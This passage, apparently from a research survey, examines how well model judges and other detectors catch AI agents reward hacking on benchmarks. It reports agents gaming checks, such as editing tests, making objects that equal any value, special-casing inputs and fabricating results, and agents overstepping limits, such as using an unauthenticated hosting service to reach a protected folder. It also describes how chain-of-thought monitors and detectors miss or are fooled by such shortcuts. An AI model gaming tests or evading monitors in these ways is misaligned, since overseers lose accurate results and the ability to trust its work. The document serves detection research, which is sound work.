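The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but also 18 of the 47 that the rules had passed, whereas the step-checking judge flagged 4 of those 47. Subtracting each judge's flag rate on passed runs from its rate on faulty runs gives 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge, so the step-checking judge did not show the large advantage here that it had on planted faults. There are too few runs to rank the two judges. The rules also can't detect repeated lookups or invented promises, so some of the 47 runs may have been faulty. In addition, the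 model was judging its own work.

The clean runs may be unrepresentative as well, because they all follow one script. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that requires the script's exact sequence of steps. The rule caught all 50 repeated lookups and flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but it flagged 27 of the 47 model runs that the original rules had passed. Most of those 27 escalated the case more than once, which the script never does. For the same reason, a judge's false rejection rate could be lower on scripted runs than on a model's runs.

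An evaluator can make planted faults more realistic by copying the ones that real agents commit. For the support desk, this would mean adding cases where the agent stops early and sends a reply that sounds final, much as Just and colleagues proposed stronger rules for 25 of their bugs. But the evaluator can't copy a shortcut that nobody has noticed yet.

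## How often do model judges miss shortcuts?

Estimating how often a judge misses real shortcuts requires runs in which solvers took shortcuts on their own, and labels that don't depend on another judge's opinion. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gets both by planting faults in the tests instead of the runs, so that a solver can pass only by taking a shortcut.

### Tests that contradict the task

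The tasks are 103 short contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 bugs in real software repositories from the SWE-bench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for each task in two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected value, so a function that should return 2 has to return 3. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. Solvers could read and edit the tests, but the researchers told them to prioritize the written description and not to edit the tests. A solver that follows these instructions fails the altered tests, so every pass counts as a shortcut.

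Zhong and colleagues checked the alterations in the repository tasks by running the altered tests on the benchmark's own fix and on an empty patch. They discarded an alteration if either one passed. They couldn't do this for the contest problems, which have no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Many solvers edited the tests, but some shortcuts were more elaborate. In one run, GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any text, which satisfied two tests with different expected text. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that a function returned a different answer the second time the test called it.

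Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, then read transcripts of passing runs. They missed 11% to 14% of the shortcuts on contest problems. On the repository tasks, Sonnet 4 missed 50% to 58% and Opus 4 missed 35% to 43%. Both sets of tasks used the same labeling rule, so the gap probably comes from the tasks or from the shortcuts that solvers found in them.

The false rejection rate is less certain. The judges also flagged some runs that had passed the original tests, but when Zhong and colleagues checked a number of these by hand, most did contain cheating. The flag rate is therefore only an upper limit on the false rejection rate.

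### Accepting the solver's explanation

For some of the missed shortcuts, the solver gave a plausible excuse. In one task, it had to make the database code in Django, a framework for building websites, use the option names "database" and "password" instead of the outdated "db" and "passwd". The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when a user supplies both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as "backward compatibility".

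Claude Opus 4, as the judge, accepted the explanation and correctly noted that the code supported both the old and the new names. But the code gave priority to the old name, which the task was meant to replace. To notice the contradiction, the judge would have had to compare the order of the names in the code with the purpose of the task. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the solver had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

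Judges made similar mistakes on TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding trajectories that *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* introduced in January 2026. For each judge, the researchers read 34 random trajectories and the judge's reasoning about them. Judges often excused a shortcut because the user in the trajectory had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about it. They also dismissed some shortcuts as ordinary bad engineering, even with a more explicit prompt.

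A judge can also describe a shortcut accurately and still pass it. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) uses a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent's visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete, and the agent can add orders to the list that nobody asked for. An agent that has finished two of four required orders can raise its score from 50% to 75% by adding and finishing four easy ones.

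Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of 25 scripted runs with this shortcut, although it usually described the extra orders correctly. Its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress. That definition covers this shortcut, but the two examples in the instructions were of other tricks. The judge caught all ten scripted runs that used those two tricks.

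### What a score of 45% means

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the TRACE trajectories, including the simulated tool outputs, with instructions to make the shortcuts subtle enough to require careful reading. Of the 517 trajectories, 249 are clean and 268 contain shortcuts, of 54 kinds in all. Three software engineers then reviewed the trajectories and accepted about 81% of them.

GPT-5.2, the best of six judges, scored 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it compared several. The paper sometimes calls this score the share of shortcuts detected, but defines it as macro F1, which is a different quantity. For one class of runs,

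F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where the precision *P* is the share of the judge's flags that are right, and the recall *R* is the share of shortcuts it flags. Macro F1 is the average of this score for runs with shortcuts and the corresponding score for clean runs.

The two meanings imply very different detection rates. Suppose a judge never flags a clean trajectory. If it catches 45% of TRACE's shortcuts, its macro F1 is about 70%. If its macro F1 is 45%, it catches only about 12% of them, and at a macro F1 of 63% it catches about 35%. Flipping a coin would give a macro F1 of about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved roughly like this hypothetical judge, with perfect precision and very low recall.

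The prompt may partly explain the poor result on single trajectories. The judge's instructions are to compare trajectories and identify outliers, which makes little sense when there is only one. The judge may therefore do better with several trajectories partly because the task then fits its instructions.

The judges also had to describe each shortcut, and another model checked whether the description matched the labeled kind. The researchers call a shortcut syntactic if it exploits the mechanics of the tests, for example by editing them or special-casing inputs. They call it semantic if it subverts the intent behind a requirement, for example by exploiting leaked information or copying a solution found online. The telecom agent's download would probably count as semantic.

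Match scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for syntactic kinds of shortcut and from 0 to 0.4 for semantic kinds. The researchers conclude that models struggle more to detect semantic shortcuts. But the paper defines the match score only for shortcuts that a judge has detected, so the scores are better evidence of how well judges identify the kind of shortcut than of how often they miss one.

People reportedly did well on both kinds, but they had an advantage. Human reviewers had to accept each trajectory before it entered TRACE, so the benchmark probably contains few shortcuts that people overlook. The reviewers agreed well with each other. The table of metrics gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.776 for whether a trajectory contains a shortcut and 0.820 for which kind it is, while the text gives 0.82 without specifying the question.

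### When judges agree with each other

The three best judges on TRACE gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time. When the researchers ran the same model three times, its verdicts agreed 90.1% of the time on average. Different models therefore agreed about as often as repeated runs of a single model, which suggests that the models on a panel would miss many of the same shortcuts.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) used two judges to label 1,258 runs on machine-learning tasks. Each task asks an agent to predict values in a table and get the best score it can on a public test set. The agent can raise this score by using a pattern planted in the data, but the pattern fails on a held-out set. In one task, each row belongs to a user or device, and part of the value depends only on which user or device it is. The same users and devices appear in the training data and the public test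 set, so the agent can look up their past values. The held-out set contains only new users and devices.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking on average, and agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs (κ = 0.87). GLM-5.2, which is from a different model family than all seven solvers, agreed with these two judges about as often. Prasad and colleagues found no significant evidence that either of the two was more lenient toward solvers from its own family.

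However, the judges had a lot of help, because their prompt named the planted pattern for each task and they received the held-out score. They agreed much less on a task with purely random labels, where a public score reliably above 50% can come only from fitting those particular labels. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 11.7% of runs on this task and GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0%, with a κ of 0.52, because they allowed for different amounts of noise.

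People checked some of the verdicts by labeling 31 runs, mostly difficult ones on which the judges were likely to disagree. Prasad and colleagues set aside the unclear cases, which left 25 runs, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of them. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, but the human label was different on 5 of those 23. The sample is too small and too heavily weighted toward hard cases to give an error rate for the whole benchmark, but it shows that two judges can agree on a verdict that a person would reject.

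Some of these disagreements may reflect different standards. The solver's basic instructions are to get the best score, and looking up a customer's past values is ordinary practice if the same customers will return. But under the judges' prompt, ordinary optimization counts as reward hacking if the resulting model does well in public and badly on the held-out set. The prompt is more lenient about forbidden access. Solvers on the random-label task often read the test labels, against the rules, but the judges flagged this only if it affected the submitted solution.

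Judges can disagree far more when nobody has settled the rules. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, describes a trial with nine judges from three model families. They disagreed on 16% to 57% of tasks, depending on the solver. In one case, they disagreed about an agent that had read the source code of a program's dependencies but not of the program itself.

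### Newer judges and longer runs

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on much longer runs. Its benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research, each with at least one shortcut. The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of commands that belong to a shortcut is one. In 128 records, GLM-5.2 inserted the shortcut and changed later outputs to match. In the other 41, the agents took the shortcut themselves.

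The judge has to name the commands that make up the shortcut. Claude Opus 5 did best. In each record, on average, it found 72.6% of these commands, and 69.7% of the commands it named were right. GPT-5.6 Sol found almost as many, 68.6%, but only 54.8% of those it named were right. GLM-5.2 found 33.0%, even though it had planted most of the shortcuts.

These figures aren't false acceptance rates for whole runs, because a judge that finds one of three shortcut commands has detected the shortcut but has a recall of only a third on that run. HackBench also has no clean runs, so it can't be used to measure how often each judge would wrongly flag one. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for the naturally occurring shortcuts before people checked them, so the benchmark may lack those hardest for a model to find.

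Much smaller models can do well on easier material. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive judges on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged 93.4% of them correctly and wrongly flagged only 2.2% of the clean ones. Its accuracy was 82.5% on TRACE and MALT, a METR collection of agent runs, and 95.9% on the other four datasets. The share of shortcuts it caught was also 28 percentage points lower on TRACE and MALT than on the other four.

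Even so, this small judge did better on TRACE than the benchmark's own results would suggest. If it judged every MALT run correctly, it still had to judge about 68% of the TRACE trajectories correctly to reach its combined accuracy. That implies a macro F1 above 60% when reading one trajectory at a time, whereas GPT-5.2 scored 45%. The prompt is a likely reason, since Quan and colleagues asked for the probability that a user would want the run flagged and didn't mention outliers.

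Detection can be more reliable when the shortcut leaves an obvious gap in the record. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector that looks for answers with no legitimate source in the run and relies on a model judge for most of its verdicts. To test it, the researchers inserted the correct answer into runs that the detector had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing accounted for the answer, and 2 of 45 in which code in the run had produced it. The researchers also checked by hand all 63 of the detector's flags for two of the solvers and confirmed every one, though this check doesn't measure how many shortcuts the detector missed.

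### The results together

The table gives the main result for each study. The percentages measure different things, so they can't serve as a ranking of judges.

| Study | Runs | Source of labels | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, October 2025 | 193 passes on altered contest problems | Contradictory tests | Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 | Caught 86–89% |
| Zhong and colleagues, October 2025 | 2,371 passes on altered repository tasks | Contradictory tests | Claude Sonnet 4; Claude Opus 4 | Caught 42–50%; 57–65% |
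| TRACE, January 2026 | 517 synthetic coding trajectories | Planted shortcuts, reviewed by people | GPT-5.2 | Macro F1 of 45% singly, 63% in groups |
| *ProgramBench*, May 2026 | Runs by four solvers with internet access | The judges' own votes | Nine judges from three families | Disagreed on 16–57% of tasks |
| Prasad and colleagues, August 2026 | 1,258 machine-learning runs | The judges' own verdicts, with a small human check | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Agreed on 93.6%; each matched people on 19 of 25 hard cases |
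| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | 169 long research runs | Planted or audited shortcut commands | Claude Opus 5 | Found 72.6% of the commands |
| Quan and colleagues, October 2026 | 5,021 examples from six datasets | The original datasets | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% accuracy; 2.2% false rejections |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, October 2026 | 83 edited runs | Inserted answers | Detector relying mostly on a model judge | Missed 2 of 38; wrongly flagged 2 of 45 |
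| Kezendirane, November 2026 | 60 order-matching runs | Replay of each run | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Caught 9 of 14; flagged 1 of 35 honest failures |

### Why the rates differ

The size of the codebase probably explains some of the variation. In Gabor and colleagues' study, the GPT-5 judge missed none of the known shortcuts on unambiguous contest problems, where the solution fits in one file. In a large repository, a judge often has to determine what the existing code should do before it can detect that a change contradicts the task, as in the Django example. The evidence for length alone is weaker because, as Quan and colleagues point out, their harder datasets also differ from the others in the kinds of task and shortcut, tool use and how people labeled them.

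A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it is given. When Zheng and colleagues gave a judge the trajectory but no evidence from the surrounding infrastructure, it missed 65% of shortcuts and flagged 62.5% of legitimate runs.

Planted shortcuts can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi's judge caught most of the planted early stops but fewer than half of those the model made on its own. TRACE's shortcuts may be harder to catch, because TRACE used a prompt with instructions to make them subtle, while real solvers often don't try to hide theirs. The miss rate on planted shortcuts is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the miss rate for natural ones.

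Some studies also define shortcuts more clearly than others. Passing a test that contradicts the task is a clear violation. But TRACE counts excessive comments and needlessly long variable names as shortcuts, and a judge that doesn't flag these may have noticed them and considered them merely bad style.

Changing a judge's instructions can also make it miss fewer shortcuts but flag more honest failures. Kezendirane tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge. With one prompt, it caught 4 of 14 shortcut attempts and flagged none of 35 honest failures. With another, it caught 13 of the 14 but flagged 20 of the 35. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 and flagged only one honest failure, so a better judge can improve this tradeoff.

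The mix of shortcuts depends on the solver and its environment. In one set of ImpossibleBench's repository tasks, Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Making the tests read-only prevents these edits, but not special-casing or objects that compare equal to anything. If edited tests are the easiest shortcut to spot, read-only tests could therefore reduce cheating but raise a judge's miss rate on the cheating that remains. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but solvers also did worse on the original tasks.

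Zhong and colleagues had more success with some solvers by telling them to submit a request for human intervention, which ended the run, if they found an error in the task. On the conflicting repository tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. If a judge misses 40% of GPT-5's shortcuts with and without this instruction, the number of missed shortcuts falls from about 22 per 100 tasks to about 4.

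## What evidence does a judge need to see?

A judge's view can include six kinds of evidence. The table lists the shortcuts that each tends to reveal and those it can miss.

| Evidence | Often reveals | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Special-casing and heuristics that fail on further inputs | Copied answers that are correct |
| Submitted files | Stored outputs, special-cased inputs, edited tests | Copied answers in an ordinary data file |
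| Record of actions | Downloads, searches for the answer, changes to the grader | Code that misbehaves only when the grader runs it |
| Written reasoning | Shortcuts that the solver plans in words | Shortcuts that need little planning |
| Internal activations | Shortcuts like those the detector learned from | Unfamiliar kinds of shortcut |
| Logs kept by the host machine | Access to hidden files, tampering with the grader's inputs or the score | Permitted actions that defeat the purpose of the task |

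### Answers and submitted files

A judge can't tell from a correct final answer whether the solver derived it, copied it, or found it by guessing and checking. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) discusses guessing and checking as a shortcut on science benchmarks. The solver's own account helps only if it is accurate. In Kezendirane's narrowest view, the judge sees only the task and the solver's final report, and the prompt marks everything the solver wrote as untrusted.

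Submitted files are more informative when the shortcut is in the code, but the judge needs the right files. In the programming tasks of *hacktrace*, some solvers could edit the tests and others could only read them. One simple classifier used seven features of the submitted program, such as how many expected outputs appear in it word for word. Another compared the original tests with the final ones. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random shortcut run above a random honest run on the same problem (guessing gives 0.5).

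| Classifier looks at | Tests read-only | Tests editable |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 0.978 | 0.614 |
| Changes to the tests | 0.500 | 0.988 |

Files can also contain shortcuts that aren't visible in the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to write a program to grade math answers and report the results of running a small language model on the problems. The agent's grader had hard-coded verdicts for the visible test cases and, for other cases, searched the program calling it for the expected verdict. The agent then fabricated the language model's results from the answer key. Its action log showed only ordinary work on its own files.

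In another task, the agent had to write a program that plans movements for a simulated robot. The program included a function that changed the robot's description so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which makes nearly any movement pass. The change happened only when the grader ran the program, so even in a complete log of system activity it would have appeared as the grader's action. A model judge that received the files' contents, their edit history and the purpose of the task caught both cases. The edit history helped because it showed that the agent had fixed the function so it could find the robot file during grading, which makes an accident implausible.

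### Actions and written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* that GPT-4o detected reward hacking in coding tasks much better when it could read this reasoning than when it could see only the actions and outputs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the reasoning helps because an action log may contain an invalid action without any sign that the agent had recognized a weakness in the grader and was exploiting it.

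Later results suggest that a capable judge can work out much of this from the actions. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) collects 3,632 shortcut runs and 2,352 legitimate runs by three recent models on command-line tasks. Removing the reasoning from the shortcut runs' transcripts lowered a model judge's AUC from 0.97 to 0.92.

A much smaller detector depended far more on the reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) trained a model with 14 million parameters on the same collection. With the reasoning, it matched a leading language model's AUC, but a version trained on actions alone reached only 0.76. The small model probably can't work out what an unfamiliar command does, whereas a large one often can. Relying on the reasoning also makes the small detector easier to fool, since it missed 23% of the shortcuts after the text was paraphrased.

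### How complete is the reasoning?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its output. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only responses over the limit earned the reward. The trained models exceeded the limit almost every time, sometimes by a factor of three, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In another task, the prompt asked for a correct program, but the reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

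Across three tasks, a judge that read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the outputs that broke the instructions. The reward depended only on the output, so no one had trained the models to hide anything. In the length task, counting the words in the output would have revealed the violation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against judging from the reasoning alone, but weaker evidence against using the reasoning alongside other information.

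Models also commonly omit influences from their reasoning without special training. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, added an irrelevant detail to a prompt, such as a passing remark that one airline had faced criticism over its labor practices, and selected cases where it changed the model's behavior. A judge then read the reasoning and decided whether the detail had played a role. When the prompt told the model to act on the detail and conceal it, the judge detected 60% to 94% of the changes, because the models tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning. When the detail was only an aside, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third, and about the same in the fourth.

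These figures are probably optimistic, because the judge knew which detail to look for. In one setting, an instruction to focus on practical factors cut detection from 16% to 5% without removing the detail's influence. A developer might add such an instruction with good intentions.

The models disclosed their use of the detail more often when using it required several steps of reasoning. In one setting, Duzan and Stickland split the fact about the airline into a chain of facts about its suppliers, and detection rose from 12% to 51%. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in reward hacking, where models often reveal shortcuts that take exploration and planning but frequently take simple ones without mentioning them. Copying a number from an open file is a very simple shortcut, so even a record that includes the reasoning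 may not show whether the file influenced the answer.

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more informative, although Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's capability and be easier to monitor, but this takes more compute.

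*Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, argues that reasoning can be useful without reflecting a model's whole computation, as long as a judge can identify the behavior of interest from it. That is reasonable for catching shortcuts, since a solver that writes "I'll copy the labels" and then copies them has given the judge strong evidence that it took one. But reasoning that never mentions a shortcut is weak evidence that the solver didn't take one.

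### Internal activations

A detector can instead read the solver's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it produces text. *hacktrace* does this for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming-contest problems. Its main detector scores each piece of generated text using activations from two of the model's 36 layers, then averages the eight highest scores. The researchers trained it on 133,009 runs and tested it on 40,552 runs on other problems. The prompts encouraged shortcuts, for example by telling the solver to pass the tests "by any means necessary".

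The table shows the share of shortcuts that each of four detectors caught when its threshold was set to flag a fixed share of the other runs. The last column covers only tasks with editable tests.

| Detector | 0.1% flagged | 1% flagged | 5% flagged | 1% flagged, editable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 79.1% | 92.0% | 98.8% | 70.9% |
| 22 features of the final files | 44.0% | 74.6% | 93.6% | 93.4% |
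| Activations and file features | 91.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge of the files | 48.0% | 68.4% | 76.0% | 6.2% |

The combined detector did best, although it also used two more activation scores. The activation detector's main advantages are that it takes only about 3 milliseconds and can give a score while the solver is still writing. Its AUC was already 0.949 with a quarter of the final turn left to write.

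These results don't establish that activations reveal shortcuts that a judge couldn't find in the files. GPT-5.4 assigned most of the labels by reading the files and the test results, so the shortcuts it labeled are ones a strong judge can recognize from that evidence. The last row shows how a small model answered one simple question, which is weak evidence of what a stronger judge would miss. According to the researchers, the text alone is enough to detect most of the hardcoded solutions.

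The detector may also fail on shortcuts unlike those in its training data. When the researchers stopped encouraging shortcuts in the tasks with read-only tests, it caught 27 of the 37 that still occurred and flagged 0.1% of the honest runs, but in a new programming environment its AUC was only 0.634. The solvers could act only through the program and the test file, so the data include no downloads of answers or tampering with the grading software outside those files. Outside evaluators also seldom have access to commercial models' activations.

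### BenchShield's model of a run

A transcript usually leaves out which files the host machine made available, what it passed to the grader, and where it read the score. Zheng and colleagues' system, BenchShield, collects this evidence. It divides a run into six stages: setup, the agent's work, the handoff of its output, the grader's computation, collection of the reward, and the release of logs or feedback. It then checks six structural properties and records a seventh, which concerns meaning.

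| Property | Requirement | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| I1, observation | Hidden material stays hidden from the agent | The agent reads the correct labels |
| I2, authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the grader | The agent rewrites the tests |
| I3, handoff | Only declared outputs reach the grader | An extra file enters the grader's input |
| I4, reward source | The score comes from the grader's trusted output | The host reads the score from a file the agent can change |
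| I5, failure handling | Crashes and timeouts don't count as success | The host treats a crashed test as a pass |
| I6, release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected | An earlier run's answer is still on the machine |
| I7, meaning | Passing the check means what the benchmark intends | The clusters are correct but copied |

The researchers wrote the first six as rules in a formal language, TLA+, and used a program to search a finite model of the run for states that break them. They also checked that the model allows at least one honest path to a reward. Otherwise, a system could satisfy the rules by blocking every run. The search validates the model, but logs are needed to show whether a real machine behaves like it.

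Before a run, BenchShield uses *taint analysis*, a technique from computer security, to look for possible routes to a shortcut. It labels protected information, anything the agent controls, failures and leftover data, then follows each label through the operations that the task files and the host allow. For example, if the label on an answer file can reach the agent, the task has an I1 problem. A route may have several steps. In the runs studied, agents most often gained control of something that belonged to the grader, then used it to make the host read a false score or accept a failure.

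On three benchmarks, BenchShield's analysis recovered 77% to 100% of the complete routes that people had identified in real runs, when the researchers combined five attempts per task. Wang and colleagues' scanner recovered 23% to 94%. BenchShield was less reliable at identifying the exact channel an agent had used, with recall of 43% to 78%.

Some channels aren't in the task files. In a task based on the game Civilization VI, an agent couldn't write to the protected output folder. It discovered that the service managing its isolated environment accepted commands without a password, and used that service to put its answer in the folder, although the grader rejected the answer. The service was part of the hosting software, so analyzing the task's files could not have revealed this route.

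### Evidence from the run

During the run, BenchShield records events such as file access, handoffs, the grader's inputs and the source of the score. A program checks the six structural properties without calling a language model. Up to six model judges then answer narrower questions, each seeing only the evidence relevant to its question. For example, one examines the submitted files and another examines the network activity. The judges can add findings but can't alter the recorded events. The whole process costs $5 to $10 per run.

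BenchShield's logs still depend partly on the transcript. The agent's commands run inside a container, an isolated environment where the host recorder can't observe them directly, so BenchShield reconstructs them from the agent's tool calls. It treats commands it can't interpret as missing evidence, and it doesn't cover programs that open low-level network connections themselves.

BenchShield gives one of four verdicts:

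- **Checked**: the run passed all the checks that apply to it.
- **VectorExposed**: the task allows a shortcut, but there is no evidence that the agent used it.
- **AgentViolation**: the agent attempted or used a forbidden route.
- **Inconclusive**: evidence is missing or contradictory, or the system can't handle the task.

To study real shortcuts, Zheng and colleagues drew 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs. Three annotators reviewed each one, and 314, or 69%, contained reward hacking. The researchers selected the trajectories, so that share doesn't estimate how often agents cheat. The annotators used the transcript to see what the agent had attempted and the grader's code to see whether such an attempt could affect the result. They needed the outcome record to tell whether the attempt had affected the score, and the task's configuration to tell whether the environment had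 made it possible.

The researchers then tested the verdicts on 60 tasks where the task files alone weren't enough to tell whether the agent had cheated. They ran the reference solution, replayed a known exploit, and had a live agent follow guidance toward an honest solution. Of the 180 planned runs, 144 were possible.

| Run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
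| Reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent, shortcut available | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 runs and was right on 121 of them, which gives its reported accuracy of 96%. It failed to attribute 2 of 52 exploits to the agent and wrongly attributed an exploit to the agent in 3 of 74 honest runs. If the 18 inconclusive runs count as failures, its accuracy is 84%.

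For comparison, Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, the trajectory and the outcome, but none of the host's records. On a sample of 40 reward-hacking and honest trajectories, it was right only 36% of the time, missing 65% of the reward-hacking ones and flagging 62.5% of the honest ones. They conclude that a trajectory alone doesn't contain enough information to detect reward hacking reliably.

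The gap is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. This judge's two error rates add up to 127.5%, compared with about 100% for random guessing. Missing evidence can reduce a judge to guessing, but it can't explain why a judge does worse than guessing. The extra errors may be due to chance, given the small sample, or the judge may have applied a different standard from the annotators, who counted failed attempts as violations.

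BenchShield's judges had narrower questions as well as more evidence, and unlike Mohammadi's support-desk test, the experiment didn't vary the two separately. The judge in Bercovich and colleagues' study had an AUC of 0.97 using transcripts. Host records clearly help with questions that a transcript can't answer, such as where the score came from, but it's uncertain how much they improve accuracy overall.

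### Shortcuts that isolation would have prevented

Some of this evidence would be unnecessary if the agent couldn't reach the grader or the answers. Zheng and colleagues examined 419 exploit episodes to determine which of six common isolation measures, used alone, would have made each one impossible. They counted a task as protected from a type of breach only if the measure blocked every episode of that type in the task.

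Running the grader in a separate environment had by far the largest effect, removing 82% to 95% of the exposure to breaches of I1 to I4. Hiding the grader's files until grading gave most of the same benefit for I1. Running the agent under an account with limited privileges removed about half of the exposure for I1 and I2, and making the task files read-only removed a third for I2. Restricting low-level system operations and blocking the internet each removed only 2%, because most of the exploits used something already on the machine.

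None of the six measures affected I5 or I7. Isolation controls who can reach the grader, but it doesn't determine how the grader treats a crash or whether a passing result means the agent did the task. In the telecom task, the grader was already isolated, but identifying the shortcut still required judging what the downloaded files were.

### When the judge receives a shortened record

Complete records can be very long, so evaluation software often condenses them before a judge reads them. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how this affects verdicts by showing a judge shortened records of runs it had assessed correctly from the originals. The study used seven models and four benchmarks, which cover agents' mistakes and safety, not reward hacking specifically.

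The records were shortened in three ways. Bundling several steps into one made judges lose 31.0% of their correct verdicts. Hiding work that the agent had delegated to another agent made them lose 30.9%, and replacing earlier history with a marker made them lose 20.3%. The marker does not summarize the history it replaces, so a good summary might do less damage.

When some steps were not visible in a bundle, judges that answered directly lost 16.4% of their correct verdicts, and nearly all of those became wrong. Judges that first had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient lost 34.5%, but in most of those cases they gave no usable verdict. The second kind of judge may still be better for checking methods, because an evaluator can follow up on a missing verdict but may never notice a wrong one.

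Restoring the original steps corrected 85.5% of the verdicts that had become wrong when the record was shortened, but it also made 5.2% of the still-correct verdicts wrong. A smaller test, with two models and two benchmarks, compared this with simpler remedies. Asking again with the same shortened record corrected 23% to 33% of the wrong verdicts, so not every failure came from the missing evidence. Restoring the order of the steps and the tool names corrected 34% to 54%. Restoring everything, including what the agent sent to each tool and what came back, corrected 74% to 83%.

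Keeping the original record available is only a partial remedy, because the judge has to recognize when it needs more evidence. Judges that could request the hidden steps still lost 25.0% of their correct verdicts when the researchers bundled steps together.

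## Can the task be changed so that shortcuts fail or show themselves?

A judge can only use the evidence a run leaves, but an evaluator can change the task. In the multiplication example, replacing 408 with 999 in the answer file exposed the solvers that copied from it. Evaluators can make similar changes without an answer file, and even without knowing the right answer. They can also look for shortcuts before any solver runs and remove the ones they find.

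### Testing without a right answer

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs whose output is hard to check. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two points in a large road network and returns one of length 34. A tester can easily confirm that the route exists, but not that there is no shorter one. But the tester can run the program again with the start and destination swapped. If every road runs in both directions, the length must again be 34. Or the tester can pick a point on the route and ask for the shortest distances from the start to that point and from there to the destination, which must add up to 34. If either relation fails, the program has a bug.

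A test of this kind is a *metamorphic test*. In its simplest form, the tester chooses a change *T* that should make no difference to a program *P*, and checks that

*P*(*T*(*x*)) = *P*(*x*)

for an input *x*. The right value of *P*(*x*) appears nowhere in the test.

A metamorphic test can also expose a faulty method behind a correct result. One of the examples in the 1998 report is a program that solves systems of equations by elimination, applied to

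*x* + 2*y* + 3*z* = 1
2*x* + 2*y* + 3*z* = 1
3*x* + 3*y* + 3*z* = 1.

The program returns *x* = 0, *y* = 0 and *z* = 1/3, and substituting them into the equations confirms that they are right. The order of the equations shouldn't matter, but if the tester swaps the last two, the program reports that there is no solution. It has a bug in how it chooses the next equation, which happened not to affect the answer in the original order.

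Metamorphic tests can detect a wrong method only if it gives a wrong output for some input. For example, no metamorphic test on the sorted lists can distinguish insertion sort from merge sort.

### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduces *isomorphic perturbation testing*, a metamorphic test for one kind of shortcut. Each task describes some trains and asks for a minimal logical rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A solver can instead answer "train0 goes east", which isn't a general rule. The usual verifier accepts both answers because it checks only that they give the right direction for each train in the task.

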